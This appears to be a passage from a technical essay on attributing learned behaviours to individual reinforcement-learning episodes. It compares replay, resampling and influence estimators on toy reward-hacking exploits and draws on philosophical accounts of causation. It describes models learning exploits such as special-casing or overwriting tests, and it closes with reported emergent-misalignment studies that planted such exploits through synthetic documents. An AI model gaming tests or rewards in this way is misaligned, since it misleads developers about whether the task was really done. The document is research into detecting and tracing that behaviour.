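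Rege's theorem concerns the slope, where this ambiguity disappears because the product of two tiny changes is negligible. The target Ψ(w) is a sum of products of a probability and a measurement, so the product rule gives one term in which only the measurement changes and one in which only the probability changes. For the first exploit, the average replay slope of 0.208 and the future term of 0.055 add up to the resampling slope of 0.263.

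Replay accounts for 79% of the slope but only 30% of the effect of removing the first exploit. A tiny reduction in that exploit's weight leaves the policy exploiting about 80% of the time in round two, so the later data hardly change. Removing the exploit cuts that rate to 10%. A researcher who measured only slopes would wrongly conclude that the sampling channel is a minor correction.

Rege also rewrites the future term in a form that is easier to interpret. The probabilities of all futures sum to one, so their changes sum to zero, and subtracting the same number from every final measurement does not change the term. Rege subtracts the measurement on the policy just after the episode. In the example, the extra weight raises the probability of a second exploit at a rate of 0.570, and a second exploit moves p from 0.803 to 0.900, so the future term is 0.570 × 0.097 = 0.055. This term is large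 only if the episode changes which futures are likely and those futures lead to different policies.

### A case with opposite signs

Replay can also give an influence with the wrong sign. Rege proves this with a two-armed bandit. The better arm always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 1 with probability just below one, here 0.95, and 0 otherwise. The policy chooses the better arm with probability p, and the measurement is the final p.

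As before, x is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A rewarded pull of the better arm adds step size / p to x, and a rewarded pull of the other arm subtracts step size / (1 − p). An unrewarded pull leaves x unchanged.

Training starts at p = 1/4, and the first pull is of the better arm and earns a reward. The first step size is (ln 3)/4, which moves x by ln 3 and brings p to 1/2. A small increase in this pull's weight raises p at the start of round two at a rate of (ln 3)/4, or about 0.275, per unit of weight. The second step size is 2, and the second round has three possible outcomes.

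| Second pull | Probability | Final p | Replay slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better arm, rewarded | 0.500 | 0.982 | −0.019 |
| Other arm, rewarded | 0.475 | 0.018 | −0.019 |
| Other arm, unrewarded | 0.025 | 0.500 | +0.275 |

Both rewarded cases have negative replay slopes because the second step is large. Suppose extra weight on the first pull raises x by 0.04 before the second round, which takes p from 0.50 to 0.51. If the learner then replays a rewarded pull of the better arm, it adds 2/0.51 to x instead of 2/0.50, which is 0.08 less. If it replays a rewarded pull of the other arm, it subtracts 2/0.49 instead of 2/0.50, which is 0.08 more. In both cases x ends about 0.04 lower than it would have without the extra weight. The average replay slope over the three cases is −0.012.

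Resampling lets the policy choose again at p = 0.51. Pulling the better arm leads to a final p of 0.982, while pulling the other arm leads to 0.042 on average, so the final policy depends almost entirely on this choice. The extra weight raises the probability of pulling the better arm at a rate of 0.275, so the choice contributes 0.275 × (0.982 − 0.042) = 0.258 to the slope. Adding the replay slope gives a total of +0.246.

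An investigator using replay would conclude that the first pull slightly discouraged the behaviour, when it was a main cause. The same happens with full removal, where the average replay effect is −0.004 and the resampling effect is +0.237. Replay gives the wrong sign in both cases, but its values are close to zero, so the larger practical error is that it misses nearly the whole effect.

In this construction, the reversal occurs only if the second step size is above 1. When that step size is 2, the other arm must also give a reward more than about 87% of the time. Otherwise, unrewarded pulls are common enough to make the average replay slope positive.

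Rege's main text attributes the reversal to a learner pulling a worse arm, getting no reward, and shifting towards the better arm as a result. This doesn't fit the paper's own update rule, which multiplies each update by the reward, so a pull that earns 0 produces no update and has no effect under either definition. In the proof, the pull is rewarded, and the reversal comes from the oversized second step.

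### What replay results leave out

Rege proves that even the most thorough possible set of replays doesn't determine the resampling effect in general. This set, called the *replay oracle*, contains the probability of every possible future after the episode under ordinary training, and the final measurement from replaying each of those futures at every possible weight on the episode.

The proof uses a family of two-round environments. The first interaction is always the same. Afterward, the learner's single parameter is 0 if the learner gave that interaction full weight and −1 if the learner skipped it. The second interaction is 1 with probability sigmoid(γ × parameter) and 0 otherwise. The value of γ differs between environments. The learner then sets its parameter to the value of the second interaction, and this parameter is the final measurement.

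In an ordinary run the parameter is 0 before round two, so the second interaction is a fair coin flip for every γ. In a replay, the final measurement always equals the recorded coin flip, so the weight on the first interaction doesn't affect it. Every environment in the family therefore has the same replay oracle, and every replay effect is zero. Resampling gives a different effect for each γ. With γ = 2, skipping the first interaction lowers the chance of a 1 from 0.500 to 0.119, an effect of 0.381. With γ = −2 the effect is −0.381, and with γ = 0 it is zero.

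The oracle lacks information about how data collection responds to changed weights. In the two-round exploit example, it gives the replay effects, 0.097 and 0.703, and their probabilities, 0.803 and 0.197. The average replay effect is therefore 0.216. Calculating the resampling effect of 0.710 also requires the probability that the changed policy exploits, which is 0.100. An investigator who has the policy can get this probability from it, as importance weighting does. The theorem applies in full when something else, such as a task scheduler, responds to the weights in an unknown way.

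### Small steps and many rounds

Real training takes much smaller steps than these examples. For the two-armed bandit, Rege proves that the gap between the resampling slope and the average replay slope shrinks with the square of the step size. The proof assumes that p always stays between some constant c and 1 − c, and that no step size exceeds c / (1 − c). The bound is

gap ≤ K × (rounds left) × (step size at the episode) × (sum of later step sizes) / (16 c³)

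where K is the steepest slope of the measurement as a function of the final p. The influence of the episode itself shrinks only in proportion to the step size, so for a fixed number of rounds the gap becomes negligible next to it.

The exploit example behaves similarly. With a learning rate of 0.4 instead of 4, the first exploit has a resampling slope of 0.0458 and an average replay slope of 0.0439. The replay slope is then 96% of the resampling slope, compared with 79% at the original learning rate.

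But a developer who uses a smaller learning rate also trains for more rounds, and the bound grows with the square of the number of rounds left. With a learning rate of 0.01, c = 0.1, K = 1 and 1,300 rounds left, the bound allows a gap of about 10,000 between two slopes of a probability, so the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees anything.

A longer version of the exploit example shows that the gap can remain. The learning rate is 0.01, and training runs until the probability of the exploit has risen from 0.10 to 0.50, which takes about 1,300 rounds. The randomness averages out over so many small steps, so the policy follows a nearly fixed path, with x rising by about 0.01 × p × (1 − p) per round. An early exploit shifts x slightly upwards, and the question is how large that shift is at the end of training.

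In a resampled run, the policy with the extra update follows the same path as the policy without it, but a small, fixed number of rounds ahead. The gap in x between them is therefore proportional to how fast x is moving. That speed is proportional to p(1 − p), which rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the gap grows by a factor of 2.78.

In a replay, both policies learn from the same exploits. Each exploit moves x by less when p is already higher, so it shrinks the shift a little. Over the whole path, these reductions multiply the shift by (1 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.56.

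| Comparison | Factor applied to the shift in x | From p = 0.10 to p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | (1 − p_end) / (1 − p_start) | 0.56 |
| Resampling | p_end (1 − p_end) / [p_start (1 − p_start)] | 2.78 |
| Resampling divided by replay | p_end / p_start | 5 |

In this model, the slope under resampling equals the slope under replay multiplied by the factor by which the behaviour became more common, and shrinking the learning rate further doesn't change this ratio. An exploit that grew from one attempt in a thousand to half of all attempts would give a ratio of 500. A language model is much more complicated than a policy with one weight, and learning an exploit on one prompt may have little effect on another. Still, the ratio suggests that a replay probably understates an episode's influence if the recorded history contains a behaviour that became many times more common after the episode.

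### Resampling only the next few rounds

Full resampling requires collecting new data in every remaining round, so Rege defines a series of effects between replay and resampling. The changed policy collects new data for the next L rounds. After that, a companion policy that kept the episode's update but otherwise learned from the same history collects the data, and the changed policy learns from them until training ends. When L = 0, this is the average replay effect, and when L equals the number of remaining rounds, it is the resampling effect.

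Adding a third round to the exploit example shows the difference. With the first exploit kept, the expected final p is 0.918.

| Rounds resampled (L) | Expected final p without the first exploit's update | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.845 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0.687 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.241 | 0.677 |

Resampling only one of the two later rounds gives about a third of the full effect. After a resampled second round, the changed policy is still at p = 0.100 but the companion is at 0.803, so the changed policy usually receives an exploit in the replayed third round that it would rarely have found itself. Adding the third round also widened the disagreement. The average replay effect fell from 0.216 to 0.073, while the resampling effect fell only from 0.710 to 0.677.

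For slopes, Rege gives the exact error of stopping at L as a sum with one term for each round that was not resampled. Each term depends on how much of the episode's shift survives until that round, how strongly data collection responds to the shift, and how much that round's outcomes affect the final measurement. The term is zero if any of these is zero.

A researcher who can bound these quantities can choose L in advance. If every update shrinks the shift by at least 10%, the bound on a round's contribution halves about every seven rounds, so a short window is enough. If updates enlarge the shift, later rounds can matter as much as early ones. In the exploit model above, replayed updates shrink the shift, but the growing frequency of the exploit enlarges it for the resampled policy. A bound based only on the replayed updates can therefore understate how long the episode's influence lasts.

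Rege suggests reading single-round scores, such as those of Hu and colleagues, as approximations to the effect measured on a nearby checkpoint with a small L. This reading gives the scores an exact meaning but doesn't make them accurate estimates of the effect at the end of the run.

### An estimator with both channels

All the effects so far require either a model small enough to work out by hand or a large number of reruns. RL-IF, the estimator of Liu and colleagues, approximates the slope from one recorded run. It tracks the shift in the weights that results from giving one record slightly less weight, through every later update:

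new shift = A × previous shift + B × shift at the start of the round

A is the matrix from the slope of the replay effect, the identity minus the learning rate times the curvature of the loss. B describes how the shift changes the data. For each record in the minibatch, B multiplies the update the record causes by the gradient of the record's log-probability, because a shift that makes a record more likely also makes its update more likely. B is zero until the policy next collects data.

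In round two of the exploit example, with the plain policy-gradient update, A is 0.366. The recorded exploit moves x by 0.789 and the gradient of its log-probability is 0.197, so B is 0.789 × 0.197 = 0.156. The estimated slope for the recorded run is 0.119 without B and 0.170 with it. Averaged over both possible second actions, the estimate is 0.208 without B and 0.249 with it. The resampling slope is 0.263, so adding B closes most of the gap between replay and resampling. The rest of the gap comes from treating the final measurement as a straight line.

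Liu and colleagues call the exact quantity RL-LOO and define it as the measurement without the record minus the measurement with it. Their measurement is the negative of a stand-in for the return, the total reward an episode earns, so a positive score means that the record raised the return. The method starts from the gradient of the final measurement and works backwards through the run, scoring all the records in a single pass instead of tracking a separate shift for each.

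The paper argues that B usually matters little. Its main theorem bounds the relative difference that accumulates between the estimators with and without B by H rounds after the removed record. The bound is (eH)^α − 1, where α grows with the learning rate, the size of the gradients, and how sharply the policy's log-probabilities respond to the weights. For ten rounds, the bound is 0.39 if α = 0.1 and 26 if α = 1, and in the second case it allows the sampling channel to dominate. Determining which case applies requires measurement.

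The theorem also assumes a learning rate that falls in proportion to 1/H after the removed record, which keeps the total movement of the policy small. The exploit model with 1,300 rounds had a constant learning rate. The theorem further assumes that the learning rate, summed over one round's updates and multiplied by the curvature, stays below 1. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Liu and colleagues measured a curvature of 2,400 with a learning rate of 0.0001 and 20 passes over each batch. The product is at least 4.8, so the theorem doesn't cover that run.

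The estimator further complicates the claim that B can be dropped, because in practice it uses the probability of an action in a given situation and ignores how changed actions affect which situations the policy reaches. For a walking robot, which can fall over, much of the sampling channel may work through changes in those situations. This matters less for a language model answering a single prompt, because the probability of the whole answer covers everything the policy contributes.

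The other complication is PPO's ratio to the logged probability, which restores part of the sampling channel, as it does in a replay. In the exploit example, the ratio alone raises A from 0.366 to 0.522, the same as adding B to the plain policy gradient. So RL-IF without B, when applied to PPO, already contains some of the sampling channel, and adding B may count it twice. Similar scores from the two versions therefore aren't strong evidence that the changed data hardly matter.

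### Tests on control tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the scores against the two-round reruns with new data described earlier. Those reruns removed random subsets of records on Ant and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and single records on FrozenLake. On the two robots, they checked whether the sum of the scores in a subset predicted the average change over its 32 reruns. They compared the scores with TracIn on all three tasks, and also with random scores on the robots. TracIn takes the inner product of two gradients and ignores everything that happens after the update.

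| Score | Ant, rank correlation | HalfCheetah, rank correlation | FrozenLake, linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 | |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.538 ± 0.165 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.461 ± 0.161 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

On the two robots, the sampling term made no difference. Both versions of RL-IF beat TracIn on average, although on Ant the TracIn result is too noisy for a firm comparison. All of these correlations are low. At a rank correlation of 0.2, the scores account for about 4% of the variation in the ranking of the subsets. The rest is partly noise that remains after 32 reruns and partly error in the scores, and the test can't separate the two.

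A low correlation also limits what the tie between the two versions shows. This sampling term didn't improve the predictions, but the sampling channel could still be strong and the term a bad estimate of it. A direct test would retrain twice without each subset, once on the recorded later batches and once on new ones, and compare the two effects. Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of retraining, but in separate experiments. The high correlations over one to five rounds came from retraining on recorded batches, which they call the ground truth even though their definition of RL-LOO lets the later data change.

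On FrozenLake the sampling term seems to help, but the evidence is weak. The gap between 0.461 and 0.687 is about 1.4 times its standard error if the two errors are independent. TracIn ignores both the later updates and the changed data, yet it did better on average than RL-IF without the sampling term. This suggests that the order of the three methods could change with more seeds.

Liu and colleagues propose that the tasks differ because of a ratio that combines curvature, learning rate and the sensitivity of the log-probabilities. FrozenLake had a curvature of 1.3, compared with 65 for HalfCheetah and 2,400 for Ant, and a learning rate 50 times higher. The ratio is about 18,000 times larger on FrozenLake than on Ant. The explanation is plausible, since larger steps move the policy further and so change more of its data. But it remains a hypothesis, because the paper covers only three tasks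 and uses a different kind of removal on FrozenLake than on the robots. The paper leaves open when the sampling channel becomes dominant.

RINSE, the filtering method described earlier, uses the scores without the sampling term. It reached higher peak returns than ordinary PPO on all six control tasks. On Ant its average peak was 1,643 (standard error 409), compared with 734 for PPO and 862 for the single-round filter of Hu and colleagues. The extra computation made each round 62% to 128% longer, and on Ant and FrozenLake RINSE took slightly more time overall than PPO to reach the same return, despite needing fewer episodes.

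These gains show that following a record through several rounds of updates helps. They are weak evidence about resampling, because RINSE retrains on recorded batches in short windows, so the mismatch that makes a long replay misleading has little time to build up.

### From returns to dispositions

Control tasks are useful for this question because researchers can rerun training thousands of times. If an estimator fails to predict the effect of removing records from a simulated robot's training, we have little reason to trust it on a language model. Success on a control task tells us less about whether it will work on a language model, for reasons related to the target, the length of training and the kind of behaviour.

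Almost every record in a robot's batch has a small, roughly additive effect on its return, whereas a disposition such as special-casing tests may depend on a few tokens in a few answers. Two rounds are also a very short time for the sampling channel. A robot's gait hardly changes in that time, but an exploit may become hundreds of times more common over a full run. The exploit model predicts that replay and resampling will disagree most when an exploit grows this much, and the control experiments don't include such a case.

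In their one language-model experiment, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to continue short prompts without toxic language, using a classifier's score as the reward. RINSE reached ordinary training's lowest test toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training did, and more than twice as fast as the single-round filter. A classifier that wasn't used in training measured the test toxicity, so the gain didn't come only from exploiting flaws in the reward classifier. Toxicity is a disposition, but here it was also what the reward measured, so the experiment shows that filtering speeds up intended learning. It doesn't test whether the scores can be used to find the source of a behaviour that the developer didn't want.

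*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) comes closer to that problem by planting a behaviour with a known cause. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters was first given ten examples that linked two made-up words, "frobnitz" and "QZXBT". During GRPO, a randomly chosen half of the answers received a bonus if they contained QZXBT. Nautiyal measured the disposition as the share of 20 test prompts containing "frobnitz" to which the model replied with QZXBT.

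In an earlier version of this set-up, which gave the bonus throughout training, Nautiyal retrained without the answers that had received it. The disposition fell by 0.350, 0.150 and 0.300 on three seeds, while removing the same number of other answers changed it by 0.000 each time. On the first seed, the model retrained without the boosted answers still used the word on about 65% of the test prompts, because of the ten initial examples. So a group of episodes can have a large and specific effect on a language model's disposition, even when the group is only part of the cause. A group effect doesn't show the effect of any one answer, however. These runs also predate the paper's checks on the integrity of its training logs.

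Scores based on gradients did much worse at finding the boosted answers. Nautiyal ranked training steps by gradient size, without using the planted word, and found boosted answers at 4.2 to 4.5 times the rate expected by chance. This matched or beat the best method that used the word on two of the three seeds. In GRPO, a group causes no update if all its answers earn the same reward. The bonus created reward differences within groups, so the steps with bonuses had larger gradients. Within the part of training where bonuses occurred, no method was much better than chance, because the logs held only one gradient per step.

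Ranking individual answers was unstable. On one checkpoint, the gradient direction scored 0.624 on one set of answers and 0.526 on a fresh set, where 0.5 is no better than guessing which of two answers in a group contains the behaviour. The strength of the disposition also varied, ending at 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 on three seeds with identical settings.

Nautiyal didn't evaluate RL-IF, which follows a record through later updates. But RL-IF also starts from the gradient of a record and the gradient of a target, and the control experiments compared it with random scores and TracIn, not with a ranking by gradient size. A test of RL-IF on a language model would need that comparison, several seeds, and a target that describes the behaviour where it actually occurs. In Nautiyal's experiment, the gradient of the planted word had cosines of 0.114 to 0.295 across three seeds with a target built from the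 model's real answers. With a target built by placing the word at the start of a reply, the cosines were about zero on two seeds and −0.111 on the third.

Replaying a run with one episode removed also requires the text of the answers. Nautiyal's training logs stored hashes of the answers, short codes that identify a text without containing it, so the per-answer study had to use freshly generated ones. Someone investigating such a run can't do an exact replay, however good the estimator. They can only restart from a checkpoint, if one exists, and let the policy write new answers.

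## Behaviours that training would have found anyway

A developer who restarts training from a checkpoint without the first exploit may see the policy find the same exploit again ten rounds later. The first exploit's measured effect on the final policy would then be close to zero, even though it started the behaviour in the original run. Replay, resampling and seed averaging all compare training with and without an update, so they can give a small estimate when something else would have produced the behaviour.

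### Exploits that hide each other

In the two-round run, each exploit has a replay effect of 0.097. But a replay that skips both updates ends at p = 0.100, 0.800 below the recorded result. The two single effects add up to only 0.194 because, when either exploit is removed, the other still produces most of the increase in p.

Redundancy also occurs in fixed datasets. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes two near-duplicate examples that each look highly influential alone, although adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one, so summing their scores overestimates the pair's effect. The same happens in the two-round run. Adding one exploit to a history with none raises the final p by 0.703, and doubling that to estimate the effect of both gives 1.406, which is far too high. Leave-one-out underestimates the combined effect because it removes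 each exploit while its duplicate is still present.

Online training makes this worse because a successful exploit produces its own duplicates. In a fixed dataset, the duplicates exist before training starts, and a developer can search for them. In the two-round run, the second exploit was likely only because of the first. The more strongly an episode teaches a behaviour, the more often that behaviour appears later in training, and the smaller the episode's replay effect becomes.

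| Exploits in the recorded history | Replay effect of removing one | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.856 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.877 |

The philosopher David Lewis discussed a similar problem in *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986). Suppose a depression causes a wave of bankruptcies, but many of the bankrupt firms were founded during the depression and because of it. When we ask what would have happened without the depression, it is unclear whether those firms should still exist. Replay is like keeping the firms, while resampling is like letting the economy develop without the depression.

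### A longer run

Resampling gives the first exploit an effect of 0.710 in the two-round run, but this effect shrinks as training gets longer. If the policy skips the first exploit's update, it stays at p = 0.100 until it exploits again, and the chance that it hasn't done so after n more rounds is 0.9^n. Once it does, p jumps to 0.803, and with enough rounds left it ends up close to where it would have been with the skipped update.

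| Rounds after the first exploit | Chance that the exploit is still undiscovered | Resampling effect of the first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.710 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.327 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| 44 | 0.01 | 0.011 |

The other definitions give even smaller numbers. A run of 45 rounds that starts with an exploit typically contains about 44 exploits, and each has an effect of about 0.0001 under replay. Averaged over seeds, skipping the update in any one round changes the final p by 0.001. These 45 slot effects add up to 0.05, whereas skipping all the updates would lower the mean final p by 0.884. The run made an occasional exploit habitual, but no single episode has an effect of more than about 0.01 under any of the three definitions.

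How soon a policy rediscovers an exploit depends on how often the exploit appears in its answers. Shu and colleagues collected 512 answers per round. If one answer in 10,000 contained the exploit, the chance of seeing none in 100 such rounds would be 0.006. At a rate of one in a million, it would be 0.95. So removing the first occurrence might have almost no effect in the first case and a large one in the second. This calculation assumes that the rest of training doesn't change the rate and that one occurrence is enough to start the behaviour, as in the example.

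### Overdetermination and pre-emption

*Causation* (Lewis, 1973) defines an event as causally dependent on an earlier one if the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. A cause is an event connected to its effect by a chain of such dependences. In the later postscripts, Lewis defines *redundant causes*. Two events are redundant causes of a third if all three happen, either of the two would have been enough without the other, and the third would not have happened if neither had. Suppose the third event is the final policy exploiting more than half the time. In a replay, either exploit alone takes p to 0.803, and with neither it stays at 0.100, so the two exploits are redundant causes.

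Lewis distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In *symmetrical overdetermination*, as when a firing squad's bullets all hit at once, the redundant causes have equal claims, so either all count as causes or none do. In *pre-emption*, one event causes the effect and cuts off a process that would otherwise have produced it. The two exploits are a case of pre-emption, because the first had already taken the policy past one half when the second occurred. Their equal replay effects of 0.097 make them look like a case of overdetermination.

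The longer run is also a case of pre-emption. Lewis imagines a man who is shot while seven other gunmen are stalking him. The later rounds are like the other gunmen, because each could have supplied the exploit if the first round had not.

Under Lewis's account of causal chains, the first exploit can still count as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024) explains this with two assassins, the second of whom holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. The victim would have died even if the first had not fired. But the bullet in flight depends on the first assassin, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has given up.

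For chance events, Lewis says an effect depends on a cause if it would have been less likely by a large factor without that cause. Suppose we reset the policy to p = 0.100 after some round of the 45-round run and change nothing earlier. The chance that it exploits more than half the time one round later falls from 1 to 0.1. Each round therefore depends on the one before, in a chain that leads back to the first exploit. The later exploits don't start such a chain, because skipping any one of their updates leaves the policy above one half.

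An experimenter with checkpoints could run these resets. But chains can give implausible results. In an example by Ned Hall, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, which lets the hiker walk on, yet it seems odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking. Similarly, an early exploit might lead engineers to repair the checker, after which the policy becomes honest, yet it seems odd to say that the exploit caused the honesty. Lewis accepts that the first event is a cause in cases like these. Other philosophers conclude that causation doesn't always pass along a chain.

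### Actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes using a *causal model*, a set of variables with an equation for how each one depends on the others. In Halpern's revised version, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), an event is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at their actual values and change the event, the outcome doesn't happen.
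3. No smaller part of the event would meet the second condition.

In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The two-round run has the same structure.

| Variable | Rock throwing | Two-round run | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST | Suzy throws | The policy learns from the first exploit | 1 |
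| BT | Billy throws | The policy learns from the second exploit | 1 |
| SH | Suzy's rock hits | The first update takes p past one half | 1 |
| BH | Billy's rock hits the intact bottle | The second update takes p past one half | 0 |
| BS | The bottle shatters | The final p is above one half | 1 |

The equations are SH = ST, BH = (BT and not SH), and BS = (SH or BH). If we only change ST to 0, BH becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters. If we also hold BH at its actual value of 0, the bottle survives, so the first exploit is an actual cause. Changing BT to 0 makes no difference, whichever variables we hold at their actual values, because SH is still 1. The second exploit is therefore not a cause, although replay gives both exploits the same effect.

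Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe a version of the Suzy and Billy example that fits the longer run better. Billy waits and throws only if Suzy doesn't. Suzy's throw is a cause if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw. A rediscovery in round 12 is like Billy's throw, because it didn't happen in the recorded run. The corresponding experiment restarts training without the first exploit, gives any later exploit zero weight, and ends at p = 0.100.

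This test requires holding fixed something that could not have happened. *Responsibility and blame*, a paper on grading responsibility with these models, points out that if Billy's throws are always accurate, we might not want to allow a case in which he throws at an intact bottle and misses. The two-round run has the same problem, because under its update rule a policy at p = 0.100 that learns from an exploit always rises above one half. The experimenter has to switch off the later updates to get the comparison.

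Whether an episode counts as a cause also depends on which variables are in the model. In Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, a model with only the two throws and the bottle shattering can't distinguish two rocks hitting at the same time from one hitting first. An investigator who has the recorded episodes but no measurements of the policy between rounds is limited to this simpler kind of model.

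The outcome has to be a yes-or-no event, so we have to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85 instead of 0.5, the final policy passes only if it learns from both exploits, and each counts as a cause without anything being held fixed. In a large model trained with thousands of small updates, many updates would each be necessary to pass some threshold, so we would learn little about any of them by calling it a cause.

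The definition is contested. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main definitions in this tradition violate a constraint that follows from the ordinary meaning of the terms. Most of these accounts also assume a deterministic world, which matters less for a single training run if the software saved its random numbers, because those numbers determine what happens.

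### Removing episodes as a group

A simpler response is to remove all the exploits together. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) calls the result the leave-T-out effect, where T is the set of removed examples. In the example, replay and resampling then give the same result, because only honest episodes remain and they don't change the policy, which ends at 0.100 under both.

The investigator has to know which episodes belong to the group, because missing even one can greatly distort the result. If a recorded history contains ten exploits and the investigator finds nine, the remaining one still takes the replayed policy to 0.803, and the measured effect is 0.174 instead of 0.877. In a resampled run, new episodes replace the recorded ones, so the investigator needs a detector that recognises new exploits. If the detector misses one in ten, the policy has a 36% chance of learning from a missed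 exploit within 44 rounds.

Scores for single episodes don't help much in finding the group. *Rescaled Influence Functions* explains that if effects are additive, we can find the most influential set of a given size by taking the examples with the largest single effects. But in the run with ten exploits, any unrelated episode with an effect of 0.01 would rank above all ten. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a term for each pair of examples, and reports that this predicts the results of group retraining substantially better than earlier influence-based methods. In our run, however, combining the exact single and pairwise effects gives a predicted effect of about 0.05 for removing all ten exploits, while the true effect is 0.877.

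A large group also makes the comparison harder to interpret. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), a study of what users want from attribution, reports as one theme that groups should be small enough to leave the model broadly the same, since otherwise the scores could be arbitrary. Lewis similarly argues, about the depression, that the further we depart from what happened, the less clear it is what to hold fixed.

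### Dividing the credit

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint result among the members of a group. Each member's share is the average change in the result when that member is added, taken over every possible order of adding the members. In the two-round run, whichever exploit is added first adds 0.703 and the other adds 0.097, so each gets (0.703 + 0.097) / 2 = 0.400. The two values add up to 0.800, the full effect of removing both.

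This avoids the near-zero scores, but it gives the second exploit as much credit as the first. Half of the average comes from the unlikely history in which the second exploit trains a policy that never learned from the first. Rege notes that Data Shapley, which applies this idea to training data, assumes that the data source doesn't depend on the learner. If we use only the order in which the episodes occurred, we get the increments of 0.703 and 0.097 again.

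The credit also shrinks as the behaviour spreads. With ten exploits each gets 0.088, and with 44 each gets 0.020, even though the first exploit did the same thing in every case. Computation is another obstacle. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), finding every leave-one-out effect for n examples takes n + 1 training runs. Exact Shapley values need the result for every subset, or 1,024 replays for ten episodes. Sampling some of the possible orders of the episodes takes fewer replays but gives a noisier result.

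### Measuring when a behaviour appears

An experimenter can measure the *onset time* of a behaviour instead of its final frequency. In the example, p passes one half when the policy first learns from an exploit. This happens in round one with the first exploit, and on average ten rounds later without it if training is long enough. If only n more rounds remain, the average delay, counted up to the end of training, is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) rounds, which is 6.5 for n = 10 and 9.9 for n = 44. As training gets longer, the effect on the final p falls towards zero while the delay approaches ten rounds.

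Deng and colleagues used onset to compare training recipes, and the same measurement works for comparing reruns with and without an episode. Measuring onset requires testing the policy throughout training. The delay in onset is also noisy, with a standard deviation here of about 9.5 rounds, so estimating the mean delay to within a standard error of one round takes about 90 reruns.

Measuring influence by onset time can also give credit to events that we would not normally call causes. In Jonathan Bennett's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. Common sense accepts that the rain caused the delay but not that it caused the fire. In training with a positive baseline, each honest failure makes the exploit slightly more likely and so brings its onset forward. The failure would get a nonzero score even though it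 involved no exploiting.

Deciding whether a later discovery counts as the same behaviour also involves a choice. Lewis asks whether a man stalked by gunmen would have died the same death if another gunman had killed him a day later, and concludes that there may be no right answer. Similarly, a coding model that learned to special-case tests might learn to overwrite them instead when training is rerun without the episode. Removing the episode then has a large effect if the target behaviour is special-casing, and almost no effect if the target is any exploit.

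### The case for accepting a small effect

One can also reply that nothing needs fixing, because a near-zero resampling effect is the right result if the aim is prevention. If the policy would almost certainly have found the exploit anyway, removing its first occurrence is a waste of effort. Some philosophers hold views close to this. The Encyclopedia cites Robert Northcott, who denies that pre-emption is a reason to stop equating causation with counterfactual dependence, and Christopher Hitchcock, who argues that our interest in causes is really an interest in which interventions would produce the results we want.

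In the 45-round run, removing the first exploit lowers the expected final p by 0.011, while correcting the reward before training would lower the average final p by 0.884. In the two-round run, the correction lowers it by only 0.141. Any single episode matters less in a longer run, and the reward matters more. A developer who finds that an episode clearly taught an exploit but had a near-zero effect can conclude that the training recipe needs to change.

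But a near-zero effect alone doesn't show that an exploit was inevitable. An honest episode with reward 0 also has no effect, because it didn't change the policy. To distinguish the two cases, the experimenter has to check whether the exploit came back in the reruns. The result also applies only to the chosen length of training. If the developer had stopped ten rounds after the first exploit, removing that exploit would have lowered the expected final p by 0.327.

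The reply doesn't extend to a small replay effect, because replay keeps later exploits that the changed policy would rarely have produced.

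## Which definition answers which safety question

"Which episode caused this?" can mean several different questions, and no single definition answers all of them. The differences matter most when a trained model does something that nobody meant to reward. In the best-known case, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports that language models trained with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks learned exploits, then also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to general misbehavior *emergent misalignment*.

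### Three behaviours traced to training

MacDiarmid and colleagues introduced the exploits to the models before reinforcement learning began, either by describing them in the prompt or by training the models on synthetic documents that mentioned them. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated both versions at the UK AI Security Institute, using open models because they had no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's tasks. For the document version, they generated about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about three exploits and trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on them. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on programming problems in which all three exploits worked.

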